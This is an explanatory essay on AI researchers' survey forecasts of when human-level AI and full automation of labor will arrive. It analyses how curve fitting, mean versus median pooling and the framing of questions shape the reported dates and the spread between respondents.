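# How wide and how stable are AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI?

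## How researchers are asked for dates, and how the answers become one curve

In surveys of AI timelines, AI researchers estimate when machines will equal or surpass people at all kinds of work. Respondents aren't expected to know the year, so the people who run the surveys collect probabilities (a small chance by one date, an even chance by a later one, and so on). They pool these into a single curve and usually report the year in which it passes 50%. In the largest survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, that year was 2047.

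Surveys ask AI researchers for dates because they know the technology and have watched it develop. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and that readers should not take the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. How informative the dates are depends partly on what respondents had in mind when they entered them, so judging them requires knowing what respondents saw on the screen and what the surveyors did with the numbers afterwards.

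### The surveys and their headline dates

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a larger survey with four co-authors. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a retrospective essay in Asterisk, counts 352 respondents. AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with few changes to the questions, and ran it a fourth time in December 2024. In late 2019 a partly overlapping team wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, reports the results.

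| When the survey ran | Who answered | Year with a 50% chance, all tasks | Year with a 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | four groups of experts | 2040–2050 | – |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 | 2138 |
| late 2019 | 524 researchers | 2060 | – |
| summer 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | 2042 | 2098 |

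The numbers in the table were calculated in different ways. The Müller and Bostrom date is a median answer, while the dates from the AI Impacts surveys mark where a pooled curve crosses 50%. The surveys also define the event slightly differently. Zhang and her colleagues asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" humans can do now, a slightly lower bar than every task. Accounts of the same survey sometimes differ by a year or two. Grace and colleagues, for instance, give both 2136 and 2138 as the 2016 survey's date for all occupations. These differences matter little compared with the size of the numbers.

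The largest jump in the tasks column came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Over the previous six years, it had moved by only one year. Grace and colleagues also widened the sample from two publication venues to six between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but this does not seem to explain the jump. In the 2023 survey, the pooled dates for the tasks question from researchers at the two original conferences and from those at the four new venues were about three months apart.

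The December 2024 figures come from an account by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered. Portfolio also reports a warning from the survey's authors that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

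The 2023 survey had this gap too. After 15% of the invited researchers responded, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who had answered as among those who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered 69% as often as the average invitee. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the missing people would have changed the pooled dates by much, but they could compare only publicly visible traits, such as region, gender and career stage, and not private opinions about human-level AI.

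### One event under two definitions

AI Impacts has two versions of its question about human-level AI and gives them to different respondents. The larger group estimates when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which AI Impacts defines as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to leave out tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if nobody buys it. Finally, they are to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", such as a world war or a collapse of research funding.

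The smaller group dates the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The exclusion of jury-like roles and the instruction about feasibility still apply, but the assumption about undisturbed science does not. FAOL respondents also answer more preliminary questions. They first date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and date that, and finally date the automation of all occupations. In 2023 the tasks question produced 1,714 usable answers and the occupations question 774.

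An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complex task, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job. It is therefore odd that the FAOL dates in the table are more than half a century later than the HLMI dates. Most readers never see the FAOL dates. Adamczewski (2024) re-analysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Seven gave a date for either event, six of them only for HLMI and one for both.

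### Two ways to ask for a date

Within each version, a random half of the respondents fill in one form and the other half fill in another. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes both forms for HLMI.

| Framing | What the respondent sees | What the respondent types |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | for each, the number of years until HLMI has that probability |
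| Fixed-years | 10, 20 and 40 years from now | for each, the probability that HLMI exists by then |

The instructions for the fixed-probabilities form describe the three levels as a small chance, an even chance and a high chance. For occupations, the last fixed year is 50 instead of 40 because of a slip in an earlier survey, which Grace and colleagues kept so that they could compare one survey with the next.

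In 2023, the half of respondents given the fixed-years form put the even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the half given the fixed-probabilities form put it 17 years away. The form would not matter if each researcher had a definite cumulative curve, meaning a probability for every future year that HLMI has arrived by then. With fixed probabilities, the researcher would give the year when the curve reaches a certain probability, and with fixed years, the probability on the same curve at a certain year.

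Each 2023 respondent got one framing throughout the survey. Grace and colleagues chose this to avoid confusing people, which is sensible for a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes. But because nobody forecast HLMI under both framings, the difference between the framings is a difference between two groups of people. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, which is enough to show that the framing affects the answers, but not whether it would change everyone's answer a little or some people's a lot.

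### From three answers to a curve

Before fitting a curve, the surveyors clean the data. If someone types 2033 in a field for a number of years, they convert it to 10. They change "never" or "infinity" to 100 million years, which puts that part of the person's answer beyond any year on the plot. They throw out answers in which the probability falls over time, because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. About 200 of the 2,752 respondents who answered timing questions in 2023 made this mistake at least once. Some of them had apparently read the three probabilities as shares of a total, since their numbers added up to 100, and the surveyors dropped those answers too.

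Each remaining answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability, whichever form the respondent filled in. Adamczewski gives two reasons why the surveyors need to turn these three points into a curve. First, the fixed-years form asks about different calendar years each time the survey runs, so the surveyors need curves to compare 2022 with 2023. Second, half of the sample gives years and the other half gives probabilities, so the surveyors can't pool the two halves until the answers are in the same format.

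The surveyors use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A cumulative gamma curve starts at zero today, climbs, and flattens out toward 100%, so it always implies that the event will happen eventually. Two numbers determine the curve. The *shape* governs how the climb begins. At a shape of 1, the event is equally likely to happen in any year if it has not happened already, and above 1 the curve starts slowly and then steepens. The *scale* stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the time from today to any given probability.

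Take a researcher on the fixed-probabilities form who answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. (According to Adamczewski's tabulation these are also the median answers to the HLMI question on that form in 2023, so the researcher is not an odd one.) Write F(t) for the height of a gamma curve after t years. The surveyors look for the shape and scale that make the following sum as small as possible:

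(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

This is a least-squares fit, which picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the three answers. The best curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It reaches 10% after 5.2 years, 50% after 19.8 and 90% after 51, so it misses this researcher's dates by a couple of months to a year.

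The curve also implies probabilities that the researcher never gave, about 24% for HLMI within 10 years and about 82% within 40 years. If the researcher had been given the fixed-years form instead and held the same view, the answers should have been roughly 24%, 50% and 82%.

Finally, the surveyors average all the respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each calendar year. If the researcher above gives 50% after 20 years and a more doubtful colleague gives 10%, the mean for that year is 30%. The aggregate curve for HLMI in the 2023 survey is the mean of 1,714 curves, with both framings pooled. It passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date comes from the averaging, so no respondent need have given it as an answer. Other ways of combining the curves, such as taking the median for each year, give a noticeably different result.

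### What the fit gets wrong

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, but each respondent supplies three points, so in general the curve can pass through only two of them. Adamczewski plotted a range of individual fits from the fixed-probabilities half and found the typical one acceptable and the worst ones very bad. He also points out that earlier analysts never explained why they chose the gamma, and says he knows of no strong argument for it.

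Adamczewski's sharper complaint is about the squared error. A least-squares fit counts a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere, even though moving from 50% to 55% hardly changes a forecast, while moving from 94% to 99% cuts the remaining doubt from about one in seventeen to one in a hundred. When no gamma distribution fits all three answers, least squares tends to match two of them closely and miss the other. In the bad cases Adamczewski looked at, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which changed the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are this poor.

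A standard repair is to replace the squared error with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Adamczewski tried this, along with other two- and three-parameter families of curves and a flexible type of curve he designed to pass through all three points exactly. None of these changes made much difference to the average across individuals. He says he does not fully understand why, but his best guess is that most of the original fits were already good enough.

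The headline dates, such as 2047, do not come from the gamma fit, so the fit is not a reason to distrust them. It matters more for individual respondents. The gap between a person's 10% and 90% dates is the plainest measure of how uncertain that person claims to be, and the fit sometimes discards those answers. The raw answers are therefore safer than the curves for measuring individual uncertainty.

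### When a stated range is a belief

This arithmetic treats answers the same whether or not respondents meant them. A researcher who has thought about HLMI for years and one who entered three round numbers to get to the next page both end up as smooth gamma curves, with equal weight in the mean. Adamczewski writes in a footnote that, because the answers change so much with the form of the question, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. Choosing between these descriptions requires signs that distinguish a researcher who really holds a range from one who does not, and four seem reasonable.

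Such a researcher would give the same range in another format. Someone who answered 5, 20 and 50 years on one form should answer close to 24%, 50% and 82% on the other, though not exactly, because people round and a real belief can be vague. But if the second set of answers described a curve with its midpoint twenty years later, at least one of the forms would not have recorded the person's view. AI Impacts showed each respondent only one framing, so its data cannot show whether any individual would answer consistently.

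A person's range of dates should also stay about the same over time if nothing important happens. In 2023, answers of 5, 20 and 50 years meant 2028, 2043 and 2073. In 2025, the same person should answer about 3, 18 and 48 years. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 again may look consistent, but has moved every date two years later. A person who likes round numbers and has no particular year in mind would answer this way.

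Often something notable happens between two surveys, and a person's forecast should then change in the direction the news supports, and by more if the news bears directly on human-level AI. A changed answer can mean that the person learned something or that they are guessing afresh each time, and we can't tell which without knowing what happened between the surveys. ChatGPT launched between the October 2023 survey and the one a year earlier, so a shift toward earlier dates is at least consistent with respondents learning from the news.

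Finally, people act on what they believe. A researcher who gives HLMI a 10% chance within five years should be willing to take a bet that pays more than nine to one if it arrives by then. Larger decisions, such as whether to begin a research programme that will take thirty years to produce results, what to tell a doctoral student to specialise in, or how much to put into a pension, reveal more than bets do. The surveys do not record these choices, and in 2023 AI Impacts offered respondents the same $50 whatever dates they gave.

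## How wide the ranges are, for single researchers and for the whole group

A researcher who gives HLMI a small chance of arriving within 5 years, an even chance within 20 and a high chance within 50 has a within-person spread of 45 years. If a colleague's even-chance date is thirty years later, the two also have a between-person spread, which would exist even if each were certain of a date. Researchers who give wide ranges are admitting that they don't know when HLMI will arrive. A group can also disagree widely when everyone in it is confident, but then most of them must be wrong. The surveys' pooled curves are wide, but a pooled curve alone doesn't show which kind of spread made it wide.

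### Two groups with the same pooled result

Suppose a survey has only two respondents. One expects HLMI in about 10 years and the other in about 50. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 years, meaning that the dates the respondent considers plausible typically lie about 5 years from their average. Averaging the two probability curves gives a pooled forecast with a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 20.6 years.

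Now suppose both respondents expect HLMI in about 30 years, each with a standard deviation of 20.6 years. Their pooled forecast also has a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 20.6 years, although these two agree completely and are both very unsure.

The arithmetic follows a general rule about variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

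For the confident pair, the individual variances average 25. Their means lie 20 years either side of 30, which adds 400. The total variance is 425, so the standard deviation is 20.6 years. For the unsure pair, the individual variances average 425, and the means are equal, so they add nothing. The rule applies exactly to the AI Impacts method, because averaging everyone's probabilities year by year gives the same distribution as picking a respondent at random and then drawing a date from that person's curve.

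If there were only two respondents, their disagreement would be visible in the pooled forecast as one hump near 10 years and another near 50. But with 1,714 respondents, disagreement may not be visible in the forecast's shape. A thousand researchers could each hold exactly the published HLMI forecast. Another thousand could each be certain of a single year, with 10% of those years before 2027, half before 2047, and so on along the curve. Both groups would produce the same aggregate forecast.

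### What respondents typed in 2023

The tables below therefore show the individual answers to the 2023 survey, which Adamczewski tabulated before any curve fitting. The middle 70% of respondents fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

Answers on the fixed-probabilities form, in years from 2023:

| Event and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
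| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

Answers on the fixed-years form:

| Event and date | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
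| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

The first table leaves out the means because a few answers of "never" make them useless. The mean number of years to a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000. With "never" counted as 100 million years, about four such answers among the roughly 860 people on this form are enough to produce that mean.

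On the fixed-probabilities form, the median HLMI answers run from 5 years for a 10% chance to 50 years for a 90% chance, a span of 45 years. Individual answers for a 50% chance run from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th, a span of 43 years. These spans aren't quite comparable, because the first covers the middle 80% of a forecast and the second covers the middle 70% of people. The middle 70% of a gamma curve fitted to the median answers for 10%, 50% and 90% runs from about 7 to 44 years, a span of about 37 years. A a single forecast with those three answers would therefore be roughly as wide as the spread of the group's 50% answers.

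For the occupations question, by contrast, the median answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) range from 40 to 100 years, a factor of 2.5, while respondents' 50% answers range from 20 to 200 years, a factor of 10. If the medians are any guide to individual ranges, FAOL forecasts differ between researchers by much more than each researcher's own uncertainty.

### How much of the spread belongs to individuals

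The medians may be a poor guide, though. The median 10% answer and the median 90% answer can come from different people, so the 45 years between them need not be anybody's range. Here are five imaginary respondents whose medians match the real HLMI ones:

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Gap between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 50 | 45 |
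| D | 50 | 55 | 60 | 10 |
| E | 60 | 65 | 70 | 10 |
| Median of the column | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

Four of the five respondents give ranges of a decade or less. The median range is 10 years, and only respondent C's is close to 45 years.

The best statistic would be the gap for each real respondent, summarized across the sample, but none of the published analyses of these surveys appears to report it. A test in the supplement to *Forecasting AI Progress* measures how far each answer lay from the median answer for the same milestone. Zhang and her colleagues cite it as evidence about "the confidence of forecasts" on nearer-term milestones, but a respondent who is certain of an unusual date raises this measure as much as one who is unsure. A single extreme answer can also change it substantially. The typical distance was 14 years in 2016 and an estimated 66 years more in 2019, a difference that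 was not statistically significant. One respondent in 2019 put the 90% date for AI proving publishable theorems 60,000 years away, and that answer is enough to add more than 30 years to the 2019 figure.

Adamczewski has published his code with the 2023 data, so anyone could calculate the individual gaps. The percentiles in the first table also set some limits on them. At least 85% of respondents put the 10% date for HLMI no more than 20 years away, and at least half put the 90% date at least 50 years away. These groups must overlap by at least 35% of the sample, so at least that share of respondents on this form left 30 years or more between their 10% and 90% dates. The real sample therefore can't be mostly people like A, B, D and E. Since at least half put the 90% date no more than 50 years away, at least half had a gap of 50 years or less.

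The variance rule gives a second estimate, from the fixed-years question of whether HLMI will exist by 2043. Someone who answers with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is zero at 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. The mean answer was 34.7%, so the total variance is 0.347 × 0.653, or about 0.227. The part that comes from disagreement is the variance of the answers. Adamczewski does not report it, but his mean and percentiles imply that it lies between about 0.04, if the answers are as close together as those figures permit, and about 0.14, if they are as spread out as possible.

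Disagreement among the HLMI respondents therefore makes up between 17% and 63% of the pooled uncertainty about 2043, and their own stated doubt makes up the rest. Although that range is wide, even its ends imply that respondents disagree with each other and are also individually unsure.

### The width of the pooled curve

The aggregate HLMI curve for 2023 reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. The FAOL curve rises much more slowly. Adamczewski calculates that it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published figure is 2116) and 80% in 2843.

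These long tails come largely from averaging the respondents' curves. If a quarter of respondents give an event almost no chance of happening by some year, the mean for that year can't be much above 75%, however sure everybody else is. The FAOL curve therefore can't reach 80% until the curves of the most doubtful respondents rise, and for some of them this takes centuries.

Forecasts can also be combined by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Adamczewski compared the two methods for HLMI, for FAOL and for four single occupations. In all six, a few respondents give high probabilities in the early years, which pulls the mean above the median, and a few give low probabilities in the later years, which pulls it below. The median curve therefore starts lower, ends higher, and is steeper in between.

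His preferred curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The gap between 20% and 80% is 55 years, compared with 79 for the published HLMI curve and almost 800 for FAOL. Besides using the median, he combines the tasks and occupations questions with equal weight and uses a more flexible family of curves than the gamma, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the median alone narrows the range.

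The supplement to *Forecasting AI Progress* allows a fairer comparison because it pools the same 2019 answers in two ways. One method averages the respondents' probabilities. The other draws a single curve using the median shape and median scale of their gamma distributions. The widths here are the number of years between a 25% and a 75% chance.

| Milestone, as forecast in 2019 | 50% date, mean | 50% date, median | Width, mean | Width, median |
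|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2042 | 2044 | 69 years | 26 years |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2035 | 2034 | 40 years | 13 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2032 | 2031 | 29 years | 10 years |

The ranges shrink by more than half, with little change in their midpoints. These are three of the more extreme cases, but the median method gave the narrower range for every milestone in the 2019 survey. Zhang and her colleagues suspect that the steepness comes partly from the gamma curve, which always climbs toward 100%.

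Another, simpler reason is that taking the median can remove disagreement between respondents. To extend the earlier example, suppose three respondents expect HLMI in 10, 30 and 50 years, each with a standard deviation of 5. Their curves never cross, so the median for every year is the middle person's answer, and the median curve has a standard deviation of 5, compared with 17 for the mean curve. Real curves do cross, so the median won't remove all the disagreement in a real survey as it does here, but a narrow median curve is still weak evidence that the group agrees.

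Whether to prefer the mean or the median depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants a probability for 2040 and has no reason to trust one respondent over another should use the mean, because it counts disagreement between respondents as uncertainty. Zhang and her colleagues chose their median method because earlier research had found it more accurate and because outliers affect it less. Adamczewski chose the median mostly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether he pools probabilities or years, and he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

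Adamczewski also objects that the mean barely reflects how confident the most confident respondents are. If two respondents say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, ten times less likely, the mean only drops to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds, which averages odds on a multiplicative scale, would drop from about 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't apply it to the raw survey answers because many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero. When he capped extreme answers first, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody were allowed to go below 10% or above 90%. So the mean gives confident respondents less influence than their answers would justify if they meant them. They may not have meant them, and Adamczewski says the geometric mean is only advisable if extreme predictions can be taken at face value.

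### Where opinion divides

Adamczewski reports how widely respondents' probabilities vary on the combined question of when all tasks or occupations could be automated. A quarter of respondents give less than a 1% chance that this will be possible by 2048, and a quarter give more than a 60% chance. For 2103, the middle half of responses runs from 25% to 100%.

These ranges are wide partly because they mix two definitions of the event and two forms of the question. But people who answered identical questions also disagreed widely. On the fixed-years form, the middle 70% of respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2043 between 4% and 75%. Respondents also disagreed widely about a more concrete event, whether machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson by 2043. On the same form, the middle half put the chance of this between 30% and 90%, and the middle 70% between 10% and 98%.

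Respondents are most sharply divided over FAOL. Adamczewski plotted the distribution of their fitted probabilities for several future years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority have very low probabilities, and a few people are scattered across higher values. For 2080 and 2100, there are two big clusters, one close to 0% and the other close to 100%. A majority think FAOL is nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority still don't. The HLMI answers are also lopsided in the early and late years, but they never form two such clusters.

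In the FAOL clusters, most of the pooled uncertainty has to come from disagreement between researchers. Someone who gives a probability of 2% or 98% adds almost nothing to the individual part of the variance, so if nearly everyone is near one end or the other, the average of about 50% comes from people who contradict each other. Few researchers seem to think FAOL is about as likely as not by early in the next century, even though the aggregate curve passes 50% then.

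The clusters are uncertain for two reasons. The fixed-years form stopped at 50 years (2073), so for that half of the sample the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 come from extending a curve past the last answer. The sample for each date also includes both forms, so some of the distance between the clusters may come from the form people received. Still, the raw 50-year answers in the fixed-years half leaned strongly toward zero. The median was 10%, and at least 15% of respondents gave a 0% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

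### The narrow band around the average

The most prominent feature of the published plots, a narrow shaded band around the average curve, shows none of this disagreement. The band is labeled a 95% confidence interval, but that doesn't mean that 95% of researchers have forecasts inside it, or that AI researchers are 95% sure the true date lies there.

The band comes from bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the people who responded, with the same person allowed to appear more than once, and recalculates the average curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated curves form the band. The band is an estimate of how much the average would have differed if other researchers from the same population had answered.

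A bigger sample makes the band thinner even if people disagree as much as before. The number of usable HLMI answers rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which by itself should make the band about half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption to their plot that the thinner band for 2023 comes from the larger sample and does not mean that respondents' predictions were converging.

In the fixed-years answers for 2043, the mean is 34.7%. With roughly 860 respondents and the limits on the variance worked out above, its 95% confidence interval extends at most about three percentage points either way. Individual answers vary much more, with the middle 70% spanning 71 points. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire plot. He thought even a 70% or 80% band covered too much of it to be informative, so he shaded only the middle half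 of the curves.

For each of the 39 shorter-term tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues drew a bar from the year with a 25% chance to the year with a 75% chance. In the preprint, they write that the bars represent "an aggregate of uncertainty expressed by participants" and not error in the estimate. They are right that the bars don't show error in the estimate, and this makes the bars much more informative than the confidence band. But the bars come from averaged curves, so they reflect disagreement between respondents as well as the uncertainty they expressed. If all the respondents were certain but named different years, the bar could still be long.

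### Who gives early dates and who gives late ones

Researchers' disagreement is mostly unrelated to characteristics such as experience or the kind of place they work. The most consistent difference is by where they studied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023 the difference between the Asian group and everyone else combined was 11 years. Time in the field and number of citations had no significant effect.

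Zhang and her colleagues also found that researchers with Asian undergraduate degrees gave earlier dates in 2019, though the evidence was weaker. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that this group's timelines were 49% shorter than the North American group's, but its regression coefficient, −0.472 on a logarithmic scale, works out to about 38%. Zhang's team tested many other traits on the same 289 people and cautions that none of the significant results would survive a correction for the number of tests. Gender, years since graduation, citations, working in academia and familiarity with AI safety did not predict the dates.

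Even an 11-year difference leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, because the middle 70% of dates given for a 50% chance of HLMI on the fixed-probabilities form span 43 years. It is also unclear what the regional difference measures. Zhang and her colleagues use the region of a person's undergraduate degree as a rough stand-in for nationality, and note that it misclassifies up to a fifth of people. Neither survey paper explains why region should matter.

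Another possibility is that some researchers expect faster AI progress across the board, and so give early dates for everything from folding laundry to HLMI. Zhang and her colleagues compared 266 respondents' HLMI dates with the 782 forecasts the same people made for shorter-term milestones. They found no statistically significant link, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

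Researchers may not realize how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to compare their own view of HLMI's timing with a typical AI researcher's. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot", while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet on the fixed-probabilities form, the median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of existing within 20 years, while at least 30% of respondents put that point either within 7 years or at least 50 years away.

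## How far the dates move between the two framings

Researchers given the same form disagree by decades, and the group's forecast also depends on the form. In 2023, the half of the sample given the fixed-probabilities form put an even chance of HLMI in 2040, and the half given the fixed-years form put it in 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than both the 13-year drop in the pooled date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and the 11-year difference between respondents who studied in Asia and everyone else.

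The two questions seem to ask almost the same thing. AI Impacts (2022) asked one group how many years it would be until they expected "a 10% probability of HLMI existing", and asked the other group "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10 years.

### Comparing years with probabilities

One group gives years and the other gives probabilities, so we can't subtract their answers directly. One solution is to fit curves to the answers and compare the dates at which they reach 50%. We can also do a simpler check using the medians, without fitting curves.

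Suppose one group is asked how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer is 40. Half of that group then gives HLMI at least a 50% chance within 40 years. If a second group holds the same views and everyone answers consistently, half of the second group should also give at least 50% when asked for the chance within 40 years, so its median answer should be 50%. Rounding can shift that median by a few points, but not down to 30%.

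### The gap from survey to survey

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answers on the fixed-probabilities form were 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. On the fixed-years form, the medians were a 1% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. If the two forms had agreed, the 40-year median would have been 50%. A gamma curve fitted to the 20-year and 40-year answers doesn't reach 50% until about 60 years. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the journal paper on the same survey, the pooled forecast reaches 50% at 45 years.

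AI Impacts had already seen the effect in most of the questions it tested on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, objected that no statistical analysis supported the 2016 claim of a framing difference. Zhang and her colleagues supplied one with their 2019 survey. They used a regression to estimate how much the logarithm of each person's 50% date depended on the form, holding background, workplace, citations and several other traits constant. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.570, with a standard error of 0.195.

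*Forecasting AI Progress* reports this as timelines 57% shorter, treating the coefficient as a percentage, as it does for the regional difference. If the logarithms are natural, e^−0.570 is about 0.57, so timelines on the fixed-probabilities form were about 57% as long as those on the other form, or 43% shorter. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the halving seen in 2023.

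Like the other significant results in the regression, this one would not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. That matters less for the form than for traits such as region, because the form was part of an experiment and AI Impacts had found a difference in the same direction three years earlier.

The 2019 study also re-surveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition of HLMI. The 27 people given the fixed-probabilities form had a median estimate of 40 years until an even chance of HLMI. The 22 given the fixed-years form put the chance within 40 years at a median of only 10%. The gap is even larger than in the full 2016 sample, though groups this small can differ by luck.

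Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years form again gave systematically later dates in both 2022 and 2023, but their discussion of the effect includes figures only for 2023. The table shows the median HLMI answers where both forms can be compared.

| Survey | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% after 40 years | 30% within 40 years |
| 2019, people from the 2016 survey | 50% after 40 years | 10% within 40 years |
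| 2023 | 50% after 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

The gap between the framings doesn't explain the drop in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, is shorter than the pooled 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also tested the drop among only the people given the fixed-probabilities form, and it was still significant (p = .0001).

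Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had respondents pick a year between 2012 and 5000, or "never", for each of the three probabilities. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors likewise asked for the number of years to each probability. Neither survey had a fixed-years group, so neither can measure the gap between framings, and both used the fixed-probabilities framing, which gives earlier dates. A fair comparison for Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is therefore 2057, which AI Impacts gives as the median for the fixed-probabilities half of the 2016 survey, rather than that survey's pooled 2061.

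### Two curves from the 2023 answers

The 2023 medians can be turned into one curve for each form. These curves are only illustrations based on group medians, so they may not resemble any respondent's forecast, and they aren't the averaged curves that AI Impacts publishes.

For the fixed-probabilities form, the medians of 5, 20 and 50 years give the gamma curve worked out earlier, with a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. The fixed-years medians were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. They lie near a gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 57.7 years, which has a simple formula:

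F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/57.7)

This curve passes through 50% at 40 years. It is within one percentage point of the 20-year answer but six points above the 10-year answer.

| | Curve from the fixed-probabilities medians | Curve from the fixed-years medians |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 24% | 16% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 50% | 29% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 82% | 50% |
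| Years until the chance is 90% | 51 | 133 |

HLMI within 40 years is likely on one curve and has about a 50% chance on the other. Someone planning a career or a long research programme would choose differently depending on which curve they read.

The 133 years in the last row is much less certain than the rest of the table. Respondents on the fixed-years form gave no probabilities for any time beyond 40 years, so the upper half of the curve is extrapolation. A least-squares fit to the same three medians has a shape parameter of about 1.3 and reaches 90% after about 110 years. Doubling every date on the fixed-probabilities curve fits the fixed-years medians about as well as the simple formula does, and reaches 90% after 102 years. Still, all three estimates are at least twice the 50 years that the median respondent gave on the fixed-probabilities form.

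### Later dates and wider ranges

The fixed-years answers don't fit a uniform 20-year delay. Adding 20 years to every date would change the fixed-probabilities medians from 5, 20 and 50 years to 25, 40 and 70, making the dates later without changing how uncertain people appear. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years would then be below 10%, but the fixed-years group's median was 30%.

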